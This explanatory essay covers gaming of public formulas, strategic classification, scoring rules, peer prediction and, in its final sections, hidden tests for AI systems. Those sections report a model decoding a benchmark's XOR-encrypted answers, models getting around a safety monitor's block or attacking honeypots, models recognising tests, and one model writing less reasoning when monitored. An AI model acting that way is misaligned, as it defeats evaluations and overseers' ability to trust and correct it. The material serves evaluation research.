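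Their model assumes that each further change is more trouble than the last, so that changing a behaviour by an amount d costs ½cd², where c depends on the behaviour. If a formula pays β for each action, a person gains most by changing the behaviour by β/c. The latest estimates come from an online appendix dated August 2026, by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*:

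| Behaviour | Estimated c | Extra actions a week at 1 US cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 1 |

More complicated behaviours, such as how much the length of someone's calls varies, were harder to fake than simple totals. People also differed in how easily they could fake their behaviour. In the 2020 estimates, someone at the 90th percentile found it 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th. These differences cause most of the loss of accuracy, because if everyone added the same number of calls, the researchers could subtract it.

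An ordinary formula uses the weights β that best fit people's normal behaviour, x. The robust formula uses the weights that best fit x + β/c, which is how the researchers expect people to behave once they know the weights. For income, the ordinary formula added 0.625 cents for each call and subtracted 0.395 cents for each text, because people with high incomes made more calls and sent fewer texts. The robust formula added almost as much for each call (0.542 cents) but subtracted only 0.107 cents for each text, since people can easily change how many texts they send.

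In the last stage, participants got a message such as an offer of up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were high earners. Some learned nothing more. Others saw the exact formula, with sliders to calculate how much they would earn by changing their behaviour. The researchers assigned the formulas and the amount of information at random. These are the typical errors in the weekly payments, combining all three predictions:

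| | Standard formula | Robust formula |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| Disclosed | $4.93 | $4.31 |

Disclosure raised the standard formula's error by 23% and the robust formula's by 13%. Björkegren and colleagues put the loss from transparency at 8% because they compare the disclosed robust formula with the hidden standard one. That is a sensible comparison for an organisation that now relies on secrecy.

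The 20-cent gap between the two hidden formulas can't come from people responding to them differently, since participants couldn't tell which formula would determine their payment. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that the robust formula may have done better because it gave less weight to phone behaviour overall, which can help even when nobody is gaming the formula.

The treatment groups were small, with 230 weekly results for the hidden formulas, 252 for the disclosed standard formula and 216 for the disclosed robust one. In the 2025 version, Björkegren and colleagues estimate that disclosure reduces the standard formula's performance by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and the robust formula's by 9.3% (standard error 4.2). The robust formula's true loss could plausibly be from about 1% to 18%. There is better evidence that it loses less than the standard formula, with an estimated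 loss 59% smaller (standard error 18.7 points).

A bigger problem is that phone use poorly predicted two of the three outcomes. Formulas with three behaviours explained less than 2% of the variation in income and less than 1% in reasoning scores. Before any gaming, paying everyone the same amount would have raised the error for income by only about 1%, and nobody can game a flat payment. Phone activity was much easier to predict, but it is itself a summary of phone use. So the experiment is good evidence that allowing for faking reduces the harm from disclosure, but weak evidence that a public formula of this kind would be accurate enough to be useful.

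Estimating the cost of faking also took months of payments. The 2026 appendix tests the cheaper method of asking people hypothetical questions about how they would respond. The researchers' model predicts that a disclosed formula built from these answers would achieve about four-fifths of the robust formula's improvement for income but none of it for the reasoning test.

### Rules that keep changing

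Many organisations deal with gaming by refitting their formula to recent data. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with three behaviours, one of which was very informative but easy to fake. The standard formula had an average squared error of 0.25 before people responded to it and about 4,200 afterwards. Refitting reduced the error to about 1,500, but the next refit brought it back to 4,200. After a thousand refits, the formula was still switching between heavy and light weight on the easily faked behaviour. Each version looked accurate on the data used to build it. The robust formula had an error of about 7 from the start. The researchers chose an extreme case, but it shows that frequent updates don't always produce a good formula.

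Hiding the updates can cause further mistakes. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) considers people who know earlier rules but not the current one, like students who look up last year's admission cutoffs. Suppose the lender used a cutoff of 1.9 last year and has quietly raised it to 2. Qualified applicants below 2 will rely on the old cutoff, and the lender will refuse them all.

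In their model, people respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one that came after it. If γ is near 0, people consider only the latest rule they know, and if it is near 1, older rules count almost as much as recent ones. Shao and colleagues prove that hiding the current rule can multiply the number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ) in some situations, which is 10 when γ is 0.9. In other situations, it can multiply mistakes by k, the largest number of different starting profiles from which people can reach the same profile.

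The factor k arises because the decision-maker learns less from each mistake when the rule is hidden. When the rule is public, people who have no chance of approval leave their features alone, so the decision-maker sees their true features. When it is hidden, they may change their features without gaining approval, and the decision-maker can't tell which of the k profiles they started from. Long memories make this worse because people keep responding to old rules after the decision-maker has dropped them.

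These worst-case results compare methods that don't use randomness, and they assume that some rule would classify everyone correctly if people knew it. They also assume that people find out the old rules, so they don't cover a tax agency that has never revealed any version of its formula.

### When to reveal a random choice

Randomness can help a decision-maker in this setting. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024) found in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* that it helps more if people see the result of the draw before they respond.

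Suppose a lender picks one of ten certificates and requires it as proof that an applicant is qualified. Qualified people can get any of the ten, but each unqualified person can get only one. If the lender always requires certificate 3, a fraudster can recruit unqualified applicants who are able to get it. To prevent this, the lender can choose the certificate at random after each person applies.

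If the lender announces which certificate it will accept before applicants get one, every qualified person can get the right one. If it keeps the choice secret until afterwards, qualified people have to guess, and it wrongly refuses 90% of them. Unqualified people have a one-in-ten chance of getting the right certificate either way, so the secrecy doesn't keep out any more of them.

Ahmadi and colleagues compare the decision-maker's mistakes with those of the best single rule it could have used throughout. When people see the draw before responding, the average number of mistakes per applicant beyond those of that rule shrinks towards zero as the number of applicants grows. When people have to respond before the draw, the decision-maker in some cases keeps making several times as many mistakes as the best single rule, and the multiple grows with the number of ways people can change their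 features.

Exam questions should stay hidden until the exam, but the certificate draw should be revealed in advance, because different people benefit from knowing them. Seeing exam questions early mainly helps students who haven't learned the subject. In the certificate example, qualified people need to know the draw to show that they are qualified, and knowing it doesn't help unqualified people get a certificate that was out of their reach. Like the exam, the coin-toss pay scheme needs secrecy, because the employer wants people to work on both tasks, whereas loan applicants have no reason to collect all ten certificates.

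Even in the certificate example, the lender has to hide its choice from the fraudster until the fraudster has picked the next applicant. Ahmadi and colleagues describe the decision-maker and the applicants as cooperating against whoever chooses the order of arrival.

### Revealing part of a rule

A decision-maker can also reveal part of its rule. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, people start with beliefs about which rules are likely, and the decision-maker can narrow the possibilities by publishing a set of rules that includes the real one. Shao and colleagues list other options researchers have studied, such as giving people inexact feedback about the rule or telling them what change would have led to approval.

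The width of a published range can matter a great deal, as the lender's cutoff shows. Suppose the lender says only that its cutoff is between 1.8 and 2, and applicants consider every value in the range equally likely. Each extra tenth of a point within the range then raises their chance of approval by 50 percentage points. That increase is worth 1 to them and costs only 0.1, so everyone who fakes aims for 2, and the lender sorts people as well as it would by publishing a cutoff of exactly 2. Small mistakes in people's guesses no longer matter, because they know that 2 is sure to be enough.

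A much wider range has the opposite effect. If the lender says that the cutoff is between −1 and 2, an extra point raises the chance of approval by only a third. The extra point is then worth 0.67 but costs 1 to fake, so nobody fakes. The lender could then use a cutoff of 0, sort everyone correctly, and spare qualified people the expense of faking. But this works only while applicants believe that the cutoff could be anywhere in the range. If they pooled their results, they would soon notice that approvals began at 0, and people just below it would start to fake.

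## Rewarding people for telling the truth

Even the lender's best public cutoff leaves many applicants faking their scores. A measurer can sometimes avoid this waste by asking people what they know and making the payments incentive-compatible, so that the truth is each person's best answer. The rules can be completely public, because knowing them doesn't help anyone gain by lying.

The standard example is the second-price auction. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The economist William Vickrey proposed it in 1961, although stamp sellers had used it as early as 1893, as Li notes in *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024).

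Suppose a painting is worth $40 to one bidder. If the highest rival bid is $30, bids of $40 and $50 both win the painting for $30. If the highest rival bid is $45, a bid of $50 wins, but the bidder pays $5 more than the painting is worth to them. A bid of $35 loses to a rival's $37 and gives up a $3 gain. A winner's own bid never affects the price, so the best bid is $40 whatever the others do, and the bidder gains nothing by spying on them.

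Economists can focus on procedures that reward honesty, like this one, because of a result called the revelation principle. Roughly, if a procedure achieves some outcome when people respond strategically, another procedure can achieve the same outcome by asking people for their private information and making honesty their best response.

In an ordinary sealed-bid auction for a painting, the winner pays their own bid, so people bid less than the painting is worth to them. With two bidders whose values could be anything from $0 to $100, each does best to bid half their value if the other does the same. The auctioneer could instead ask them for their values and bid half on their behalf. If someone who valued the painting at $40 claimed $60, the auctioneer would bid $30 for them instead of $20. They could have bid $30 in the ordinary auction but had no reason to, so they have no reason to lie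 to the auctioneer.

The principle assumes that the organiser will follow the announced rules, and that people can report everything relevant and will work out their best strategy. Even then, there may be other equilibria (stable patterns of behaviour in which nobody gains by being the only one to change) where people lie.

It also assumes that the new procedure can keep any expense or effort that made the old one work. If the lender dropped its cutoff and asked applicants for their true scores, they could lie without expense or effort, and everyone would claim to be qualified.

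### Scoring a rain forecast

Suppose a weather forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. Nobody else can see this belief, but everybody will see whether it rains. A proper scoring rule pays forecasters for probability forecasts in such a way that they expect to earn the most when they report their real belief. The best-known one is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It penalises the forecaster by the square of the error, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0.

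If the forecaster reports 0.7 and it rains, the loss is 0.3² = 0.09. If it stays dry, the loss is 0.7² = 0.49. The expected loss is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If the forecaster reported 1 instead, the loss would be 0 if it rained and 1 if it didn't, for an expected loss of 0.30.

A penalty equal to the absolute error sounds just as reasonable, but it rewards exaggeration:

| Reported chance of rain | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
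|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 70% (honest) | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

When forecasts are scored by absolute error, anyone who thinks rain is more likely than not gets the best expected score by calling it certain. A forecaster who read the scoring rule carefully would therefore stop giving useful probabilities, and could do so without cheating.

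The squared error works for every belief. If p is the forecaster's real belief and r is the report, the expected loss is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), which comes from the uncertainty of the weather. The other part, (r − p)², is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when the forecaster reports honestly.

The rule is weak against small lies because the average cost of a lie is the square of its distance from the truth. If the penalty is in dollars, reporting 80% instead of 70% costs the forecaster an average of one cent, and reporting 71% costs a hundredth of a cent. The employer can multiply all the payments by 100 and the rule stays proper, but a ten-point lie then costs only $1 on average, while a badly wrong forecast can cost nearly $100.

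Other proper rules have different drawbacks. The logarithmic rule scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, so a forecaster who calls something impossible gets an infinite penalty if it happens. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) finds no clear reason to prefer one proper rule in most situations, and cites an experiment in which three such rules produced essentially the same forecasts. Researchers also use proper scoring rules to measure how well AI models judge their own confidence.

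### Comparing answers that nobody can check

Proper scoring rules need an outcome to compare with the forecast. Often there isn't one, as when a website asks whether a meal was good. The site could pay reviewers for agreeing with each other, but this discourages them from reporting unusual opinions. Someone who has a bad meal at a popular restaurant will expect the next reviewer to like the food, and can earn more by pretending to like it too.

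Miller and colleagues developed peer prediction to reward people for telling the truth. A review site using this method treats each review as a forecast of what another reviewer will write, and scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule.

Their example has two kinds of product, which could be restaurants. Half are strong and serve good meals 85% of the time, and the rest are weak and serve them 45% of the time. Nobody knows which kind a particular restaurant is. A diner should think the next diner has a 71% chance of a good meal if their own was good, and a 54% chance if it was bad. So even after a bad meal, a diner is more likely to agree with the next reviewer by writing "good".

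With peer prediction, the site turns a review of "good" into a forecast of 71% and a review of "bad" into a forecast of 54%. If it uses the Brier rule and other reviewers are honest, these are the expected losses:

| The diner's meal | Loss from writing "good" | Loss from writing "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Bad | 0.28 | 0.25 |

Honesty is now the best strategy in both cases. After a bad meal, the diner's own forecast is 54%, and writing "bad" gets the site to use that forecast. The site does the calculations for diners, who have to trust that they are right.

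A site that publishes reviews as they arrive can compare each one with the next. But the last reviewer can't be compared with a later one, so they have no reason to be honest. The second-to-last reviewer, who is compared with the last, then has no reason to be honest either, and so on back to the first. Miller and colleagues suggest withholding the last few reviews until they are all in, then comparing them with each other.

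The site also needs the probabilities, and reviewers have to agree with them. It can estimate them from past reviews, but reviewers may have other information. Miller and colleagues imagine an economist on a grant panel who can guess what the computer scientists will think of a proposal. If the panel asks only for the economist's own opinion, the economist may distort it so that the forecast based on it better matches the computer scientists' opinions.

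### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

In 2004, the psychologist Drazen Prelec published a method that works even if the organiser doesn't know the probabilities. He called it the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each possible answer. People earn more if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted, and if their own predictions are accurate. Someone who gives answer k scores

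ln(x̄ₖ/ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ/x̄ⱼ)

Here x̄ₖ is the share of people who gave answer k, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of the shares people predicted for that answer. The person's own prediction for answer j is yⱼ, and α is a positive number that sets the weight on predictions.

Suppose a large crowd of diners reviews a weak restaurant, where 45% of meals are good. Everyone is honest, so those who had a good meal predict that 71% will write "good", and the others predict 54%. With α equal to 1, the scores are:

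| | Wrote "good" | Wrote "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 45% | 55% |
| Average predicted share | 60.9% | 37.5% |
| Score for the answer | −0.30 | +0.38 |
| Score for the prediction | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Total | −0.45 | +0.37 |

"Bad" was surprisingly common, so the diners who wrote it scored well. They would have scored badly at a strong restaurant, and diners don't know whether the restaurant is strong when they write their reviews. Averaged over both possibilities, an honest review has the higher expected score. After a bad meal, a diner expects 0.15 for writing "bad" and −0.19 for writing "good". After a good meal, a diner expects 0.04 for "good" and −0.34 for "bad".

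People gain by answering honestly because they treat their own experience as evidence about other people's. Someone who has had a bad meal thinks bad meals are more common than the average diner thinks they are, and so expects the group to underestimate how common they are.

The method only works if people start from the same background beliefs and update them correctly. Prelec's version also needs a large group, though researchers have since designed versions for yes-or-no questions that work with as few as three people. Everyone also has to answer an extra question, which some people will find much harder than giving their own review.

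### When everyone gives the same answer

The proof that honesty is best in peer prediction assumes that the other reviewers are honest. Suppose instead that all diners write "good" about every restaurant, which makes the reviews worthless. The site then forecasts a 71% chance that each next review will be "good". It always is, so each diner loses only 0.08, compared with an average of 0.22 if everyone were honest. A diner who wrote "bad" instead would also lose 0.22, so nobody has a reason to switch.

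Miller and colleagues' method can charge each reviewer's payment to another reviewer, so that the payments add up to zero and the group as a whole gains nothing. But a group that always writes "good" then earns the same total as an honest group, without the effort of forming an opinion.

Prelec's method gives people less reason to do this. If everyone writes "good" and predicts that everyone will, the answer is no more common than predicted and everyone scores 0. In the restaurant example, honest diners on average gain 0.08 for their answers and lose 0.08 × α on their predictions, so they do better than the group that always writes "good" if α is below 1, and equally well if α is 1.

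In 2013, the computer scientists Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed another solution for people who answer several similar questions. A simple version pays two reviewers one point if they agree about the same restaurant, and takes a point away if one's review of a second restaurant agrees with the other's review of a third. These are the results with the same restaurants as before:

| What the reviewers do | Agree on the same restaurant | Agree on different restaurants | Average payment |
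|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 62.5% | 54.5% | 0.08 |
| Always write "good" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Go by the restaurant's name | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Always writing "good" no longer pays, and the site doesn't need to know any probabilities. But reviewers can still coordinate on something irrelevant that differs between restaurants. For example, if half the restaurants have names beginning with A to M, reviewers who all write "good" for only those restaurants earn six times as much as honest reviewers, without eating at any restaurant.

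The site could deter this by sending its own inspector to a few randomly chosen restaurants and penalising reviewers who are often wrong. The site would again have to keep a random choice secret, and the method only works where an inspector can judge the answer. Miller and colleagues similarly suggest bringing in an outside expert when a group's ratings look suspicious. The same problem could arise when researchers use peer prediction among AI models, since similar models may share irrelevant habits.

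### What the guarantees assume

All these methods come with a proof that honesty is the best choice, at least when others are honest. The proofs depend on four assumptions about the people involved:

- The organiser knows how they value the payments.
- They have no other stake in the answer.
- They don't collude.
- They understand the procedure or trust whoever explains it.

The Brier rule assumes that people want to maximise their average earnings. Risk-averse people tend to report something closer to 50%. For example, suppose a forecaster earns $1 minus the squared error, and their satisfaction rises with the square root of their earnings. If they believe there is a 70% chance of rain, they would do best to report about 65%. One solution is to pay people in chances of winning a fixed prize. In theory, even risk-averse people want the highest overall chance of winning, so they do best to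 report what they believe.

Outside stakes are a particular problem because small lies cost little. Suppose an umbrella company secretly pays the forecaster two cents for each percentage point in the forecast. If the employer charges $10 times the squared error, the forecaster earns most on average by adding ten points to every forecast. In general, if the company pays b for raising the forecast from 0 to 100% and the employer charges a times the squared error, the forecaster adds b/(2a). The employer can reduce the exaggeration to one point by charging $100 instead of $10, but has to know roughly how large the bribe could be to choose the right charge. In most of the cases in earlier sections, such as loans and tax audits, people want a good score only because of the outside stake.

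Bidders can defeat even the second-price auction by colluding. If one bidder values the painting at $40, another at $30, and nobody else wants it, the second can agree to bid nothing. The first then gets the painting for free, and the two can share the $30 the first would have paid. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, points out that the usual theory assumes people have no further dealings with each other once the procedure is over.

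People may also have good reason to distrust the organiser. In a second-price auction, a dishonest seller who sees a bid of $40 can invent a rival bid of $39 to raise the price. Organisers can also be mistaken. The programme that matches American medical graduates with hospitals once wrongly told them that it was in their interest to rank jobs truthfully. Google made a similar false claim about its early advertising auctions. Li thinks both were genuine mistakes.

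### When explaining the payments makes people less honest

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested how people behave when they know the payment rule of a procedure designed to reward truthful answers. They used a version of the Brier rule that pays in chances of winning $8, so risk aversion shouldn't affect the answers.

University of Pittsburgh students saw a red urn and a blue urn, learned the chance that a computer would select the red one, and then had to report that chance. The correct answer was on the screen, so any other report was false. Each student did this ten times, with chances of 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. They also made harder guesses after seeing balls drawn from the selected urn.

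Everyone learned that accurate reports gave them the best chance of winning. Beyond this, Danz and colleagues varied how much they explained, with about 60 students in each group:

| What students learned about the payments | False reports |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 21.7% |
| A short description of the procedure | 24.5% |
| The procedure and the exact chances of winning for every report | 41.5% |
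| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% |

Giving students the full details nearly doubled the overall rate of false reports. When the true chance wasn't 50%, the rate rose from 20.3% to 52.8%, and the false reports tended to be too close to 50%. Another group got no details in advance but saw their chances of winning after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% at the start to 34.2% in the last two rounds.

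The numbers that students saw make this understandable. If the chance of red is 80%, these are some of the possible reports:

| Reported chance of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Reporting 70% slightly lowers the overall chance of winning. It looks like a good deal because it raises the chance of winning by 15 points if the result is blue and lowers it by only five if the result is red, but red is four times as likely. One student reported 50% because it gave a 75% chance of winning either way. These students weren't gaming the rule, because they lowered their own chances of winning.

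Confusion about the task can't explain the difference between the groups, because they all had the same task. Danz and colleagues estimate that confusion accounts for 38% of the false reports in the full-details group when the true chance wasn't 50%. They attribute about 25% to trouble combining the two chances of winning, since the calculator reduced false reports by roughly that much, and the remaining 37% to other features of the payments. They also showed 162 people the pairs of chances without asking for any beliefs, and most didn't choose the pair with the best overall chance.

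The effect seems smaller for real uncertainty. When students had to work out a probability from the balls they saw, 33% of reports in the full-details group were more than 15 points off, compared with 25–28% in most of the other groups. This comparison is less precise because people also make honest mistakes when calculating probabilities.

Even so, the distortion can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, in which men had been more confident than women of equal ability that they would win a tournament. Among participants who weren't given the payment details, men rated their chances of coming first 15 points higher than women did. Among those who were, the gap was four points and could have been due to chance.

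Other payment methods have the same problem. When Danz and colleagues tested the ordinary Brier rule with money payments, giving people full details of the payments raised false reports from 25.6% to 39.2%. *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* (Sun, 2022) finds a similar effect with a method that compares people's reports with a random number, and attributes it to misunderstanding. A later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concludes that the most popular methods of measuring beliefs discourage honest reports.

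The simplest response is to tell people that honesty is best and explain little else. This makes the measurement more accurate, and only one of the 60 students who got no details asked for them afterwards. But it relies entirely on trust, and Danz and colleagues are uncomfortable with it because the payments no longer motivate people to be honest. The short description is a reasonable compromise because it produced about as few false reports as no description, and mathematically inclined students could use it to check for themselves that honesty is best.

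Students playing for $8 may also be less trusting, or less doubtful, than people with more to lose. The medical matching programme now uses a method that makes truthful ranking the best choice in practice, and it tells applicants so. In a survey that Li cites, 17% of respondents still said they hadn't ranked jobs truthfully. Applicants to Israeli psychology programmes got a lecture on why honesty was best, but some ranked a place without a scholarship above the same place with one.

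### Making honesty easier to see

People can rely less on trust if they can see for themselves that honesty is best. In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. A bidder who values a painting at $40 should stay in while the price is below $40 and then drop out. In theory, this auction is equivalent to a second-price auction, because choosing when to drop out is the same as choosing a bid.

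In practice, people find it much easier to bid honestly in an ascending auction than in a second-price auction. Li describes a 1987 experiment in which participants knew exactly what a prize was worth to them and took part in 30 auctions. With honest bidding, the price should equal the second-highest value. This happened in 76% of the ascending auctions but in no more than 20% of the second-price auctions, and repetition didn't solve the problem.

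Li's explanation is that honesty in the ascending auction is obvious in a precise sense. At the point where an honest strategy and another strategy first differ, the worst possible result of continuing honestly is at least as good as the best possible result of the alternative. Li calls a procedure with this property obviously strategy-proof. Suppose the item is worth $40 to a bidder and the price has reached $30. Dropping out earns the bidder nothing, while staying in until $40 earns nothing at worst. In a second-price auction, an honest bid of $40 might lose while a bid of $50 might win at a low price, so the bidder has to compare the two bids case by case.

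This also reduces the need to trust the organiser. In an auction that ended in 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission paid television stations to give up their broadcasting rights. It made each station a series of falling offers, and a station could leave at any time and stay on the air. The software that set the offers had to solve a problem with up to 2.7 million possible conflicts between stations, and few owners could have checked the results. They didn't need to, because they lost nothing by continuing as long as an offer was worth more to them than staying on the air.

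A procedure can pass Li's test and still be hard to follow. In a chess position where White can force a win, the winning strategy passes, because its worst result is a win and no other strategy can do better. Players often miss it because finding it requires planning many moves ahead.

No proper scoring rule for a rain forecast can guarantee that an honest forecast pays at least as much as any other, whatever the weather. Suppose a forecast of 70% always paid at least as much as a forecast of 60%. Someone who believed 60% could then report 70% without losing anything, so the rule wouldn't reward that person for honesty. To reward honesty for both beliefs, the rule has to pay more for the 70% forecast if it rains and more for the 60% forecast if it stays dry.

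The measurer can still increase the expected loss from lying by asking a simpler question. If the forecaster only has to say whether rain is more likely than not, and earns $1 for being right, someone who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects to earn 70 cents by saying yes and 30 cents by saying no. Lying costs 40 cents on average, compared with one cent for a ten-point lie under the Brier rule. But the measurer learns less, because forecasters who believe 70% and 95% give the same answer.

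Danz and colleagues recommend this when a rough answer is enough. For example, if a theory predicts that people will act differently once they think something is more than 30% likely, a researcher can ask only whether their estimate is above or below 30%. The original experiment on gender and competition paid participants $1 for correctly guessing their rank in a group of four. Their guesses showed a gender difference in confidence that detailed payments for exact probabilities later hid.

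## Hidden tests for AI systems

When a company publishes its AI model's test score, either the company or the model could have gamed the test. The company wants customers and investors to think well of the model, and could train it on the test questions. The model may behave differently if it infers that it is being tested. Hiding information from one of them may not stop the other from gaming the test.

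Suppose a company writes 500 tests to find out whether its coding assistant deletes files without permission. If the tests are online, they may end up in the text the next model learns from, even if nobody means to cheat. To prevent this, the company has to keep the tests private.

If the company rewards the model during training for passing the same 500 tests, a perfect score may show only that the model can handle those 500 situations. The company then needs another measure that it keeps out of training, though its staff can know all about it. A model may also recognise a new test, perhaps because the file names look made up, and take more care than usual, so the test has to look like ordinary use.

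### How a model decoded the answers to its own test

BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are on the web but hard to find. Anthropic ran its model Claude Opus 4.6 on it, with several copies working together. In two cases the model inferred that it was being tested, identified the benchmark and decoded the answers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*.

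The model had started by searching for the answer honestly. In one case it went through about 30 million tokens of material in twelve languages. After hundreds of failed searches, it began examining the question itself, which was so oddly specific that it looked like an exam question. The model went through known benchmarks, ruled out GAIA after checking 122 of its questions, and concluded that the question came from BrowseComp.

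The benchmark's answers were online, encrypted with XOR, a method that anyone with the key can reverse. Claude found the method and the key in the benchmark's public code and wrote a program to decode the answers. Its web tool couldn't read the encrypted file, so it found another copy on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data, and decoded all 1,266 answers. It then confirmed the answer with an ordinary search in one of the two cases, but submitted the decoded answer without that check in the other.

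The model tried the same thing on 16 other questions and failed, for example because a website required a login. In four cases it ended up searching only for the benchmark instead of the answer, and never gave a usable answer.

In the run with several agents, 11 answers (0.87% of the questions) came from benchmark material, including the two that Claude decoded. With a single agent, the share was 0.24%. This had little effect on the score, according to the March 2026 corrections in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. When Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran the 11 questions, the model got eight right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic marked the single agent's three suspect answers as wrong without a rerun, which lowered the single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

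BrowseComp's encryption failed Kerckhoffs's principle because the key was as public as the method. XOR encryption is unbreakable if the key is random, the same length as the message, used only once and kept secret. But researchers who run BrowseComp need the answers to grade their models, so the key was available to everyone. The encryption could still keep readable answers out of search results and training data, since the programs that collect training data don't search for keys. It therefore offered some protection against accidental training on the answers, but none against a model that was searching for them.

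A benchmark's owner could instead keep the answers on a private server and mark submissions there, as Kaggle does, while limiting what contestants learn from repeated attempts. Anthropic doesn't consider Claude's behaviour a safety failure, because nobody had told the model to stay away from the answers. But it urged researchers to treat protecting tests as a continuing contest instead of something they design once.

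### Tests that a company keeps out of training

OpenAI built two of its safety tests for GPT-6 Astra only after it finished training the model. In one test, another AI model has just blocked one of the tested model's commands as unsafe. The tested model passes if it stops or looks for a safer way to do the job. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra never did. The other test uses warnings and access errors in office work. Sol looked for a way past them in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

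OpenAI can't have trained its models for tests that didn't exist yet, so these results are better evidence than scores on familiar tests. The same is partly true of a third test, which OpenAI developed after a security incident involving Hugging Face. OpenAI took the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark, in which a model has to break into a target and retrieve a secret text, and planted a second copy of the secret in equipment that the model was not supposed to attack. Sol attacked this trap, or honeypot, in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI hadn't trained Astra on traps designed to resemble this one, but it had penalised cheating on other tasks, so the test shows whether the effect of those penalties extended to this task.

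OpenAI warns that a result of zero on two kinds of trap doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary. The tests will also be less independent for later models, because even if OpenAI never trains on them, its staff can keep whichever changes to a new model improve the results. The tests then become less reliable, much as a leaderboard does with repeated use.

A test that is new to the model can still be recognizable as a test. On the honeypot problems, Astra's reasoning often included discussion of whether the task was intentionally impossible.

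### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is researchers' term for a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. The easiest way to detect it is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Researchers can also examine activity inside the model, or ask it to sort conversations into tests and real use. The Decoder describes a 2025 study in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 out of 1 at such sorting when the material involved models working as agents.

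By October 2025, models' awareness of being evaluated was already spoiling tests. That month, Anthropic withheld the full results of a set of tests in which a model could commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. Claude Haiku 4.5 had often written that the scenarios looked like tests. The tests were variants of only three stories, so Anthropic expected the model to recognise them even when it didn't say so (quoted in Willison, 2025).

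The newest models seem to recognise tests more often than their predecessors:

| Model | Test material | Share showing awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's automated audits | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's automated audits | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's automated audits | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's automated audits | 43% |
| GPT-5.5, very high effort | Apollo's scenarios | 27.7% |
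| GPT-6 Astra, very high effort | Apollo's scenarios | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Apollo's scenarios | 50.6% |

The Claude figures appear in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. They are based on readings of the models' internal activity and include only transcripts in which those readings connect awareness of being tested to something the model chose to do. The other figures come from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and include every sample in which the model mentioned a test in its reasoning. The two sets therefore can't show whether Claude or GPT is more aware of being tested.

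Chinese models are catching up with US models at detecting safety tests. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, gave the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for evaluation awareness (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). Chinese models had scored near zero only months earlier (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*).

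Some models even recognise the tester. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Meta's Muse Spark named Apollo and another evaluator, METR, in its reasoning and called their scenarios "classic alignment honeypots". According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo had earlier cited evaluation awareness as a reason it couldn't properly assess Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo similarly concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about the model either way.

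Counting remarks about being tested in the chain of thought misses any awareness that a model doesn't write down. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol does, and sometimes writes much less when it learns that a monitor is reading. If a company penalised its models for mentioning tests, they would probably mention them less often without becoming less aware of them. The chain of thought is therefore another measure to keep out of training. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought in training.

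### What models do when they suspect a test

Cheema objects that Anthropic's 43% figure doesn't show how much awareness of being tested changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because a model that suspects a test but behaves as usual doesn't distort the measurement. To find out whether awareness has an effect, researchers have to change what a model believes about its situation and see whether its behaviour changes.

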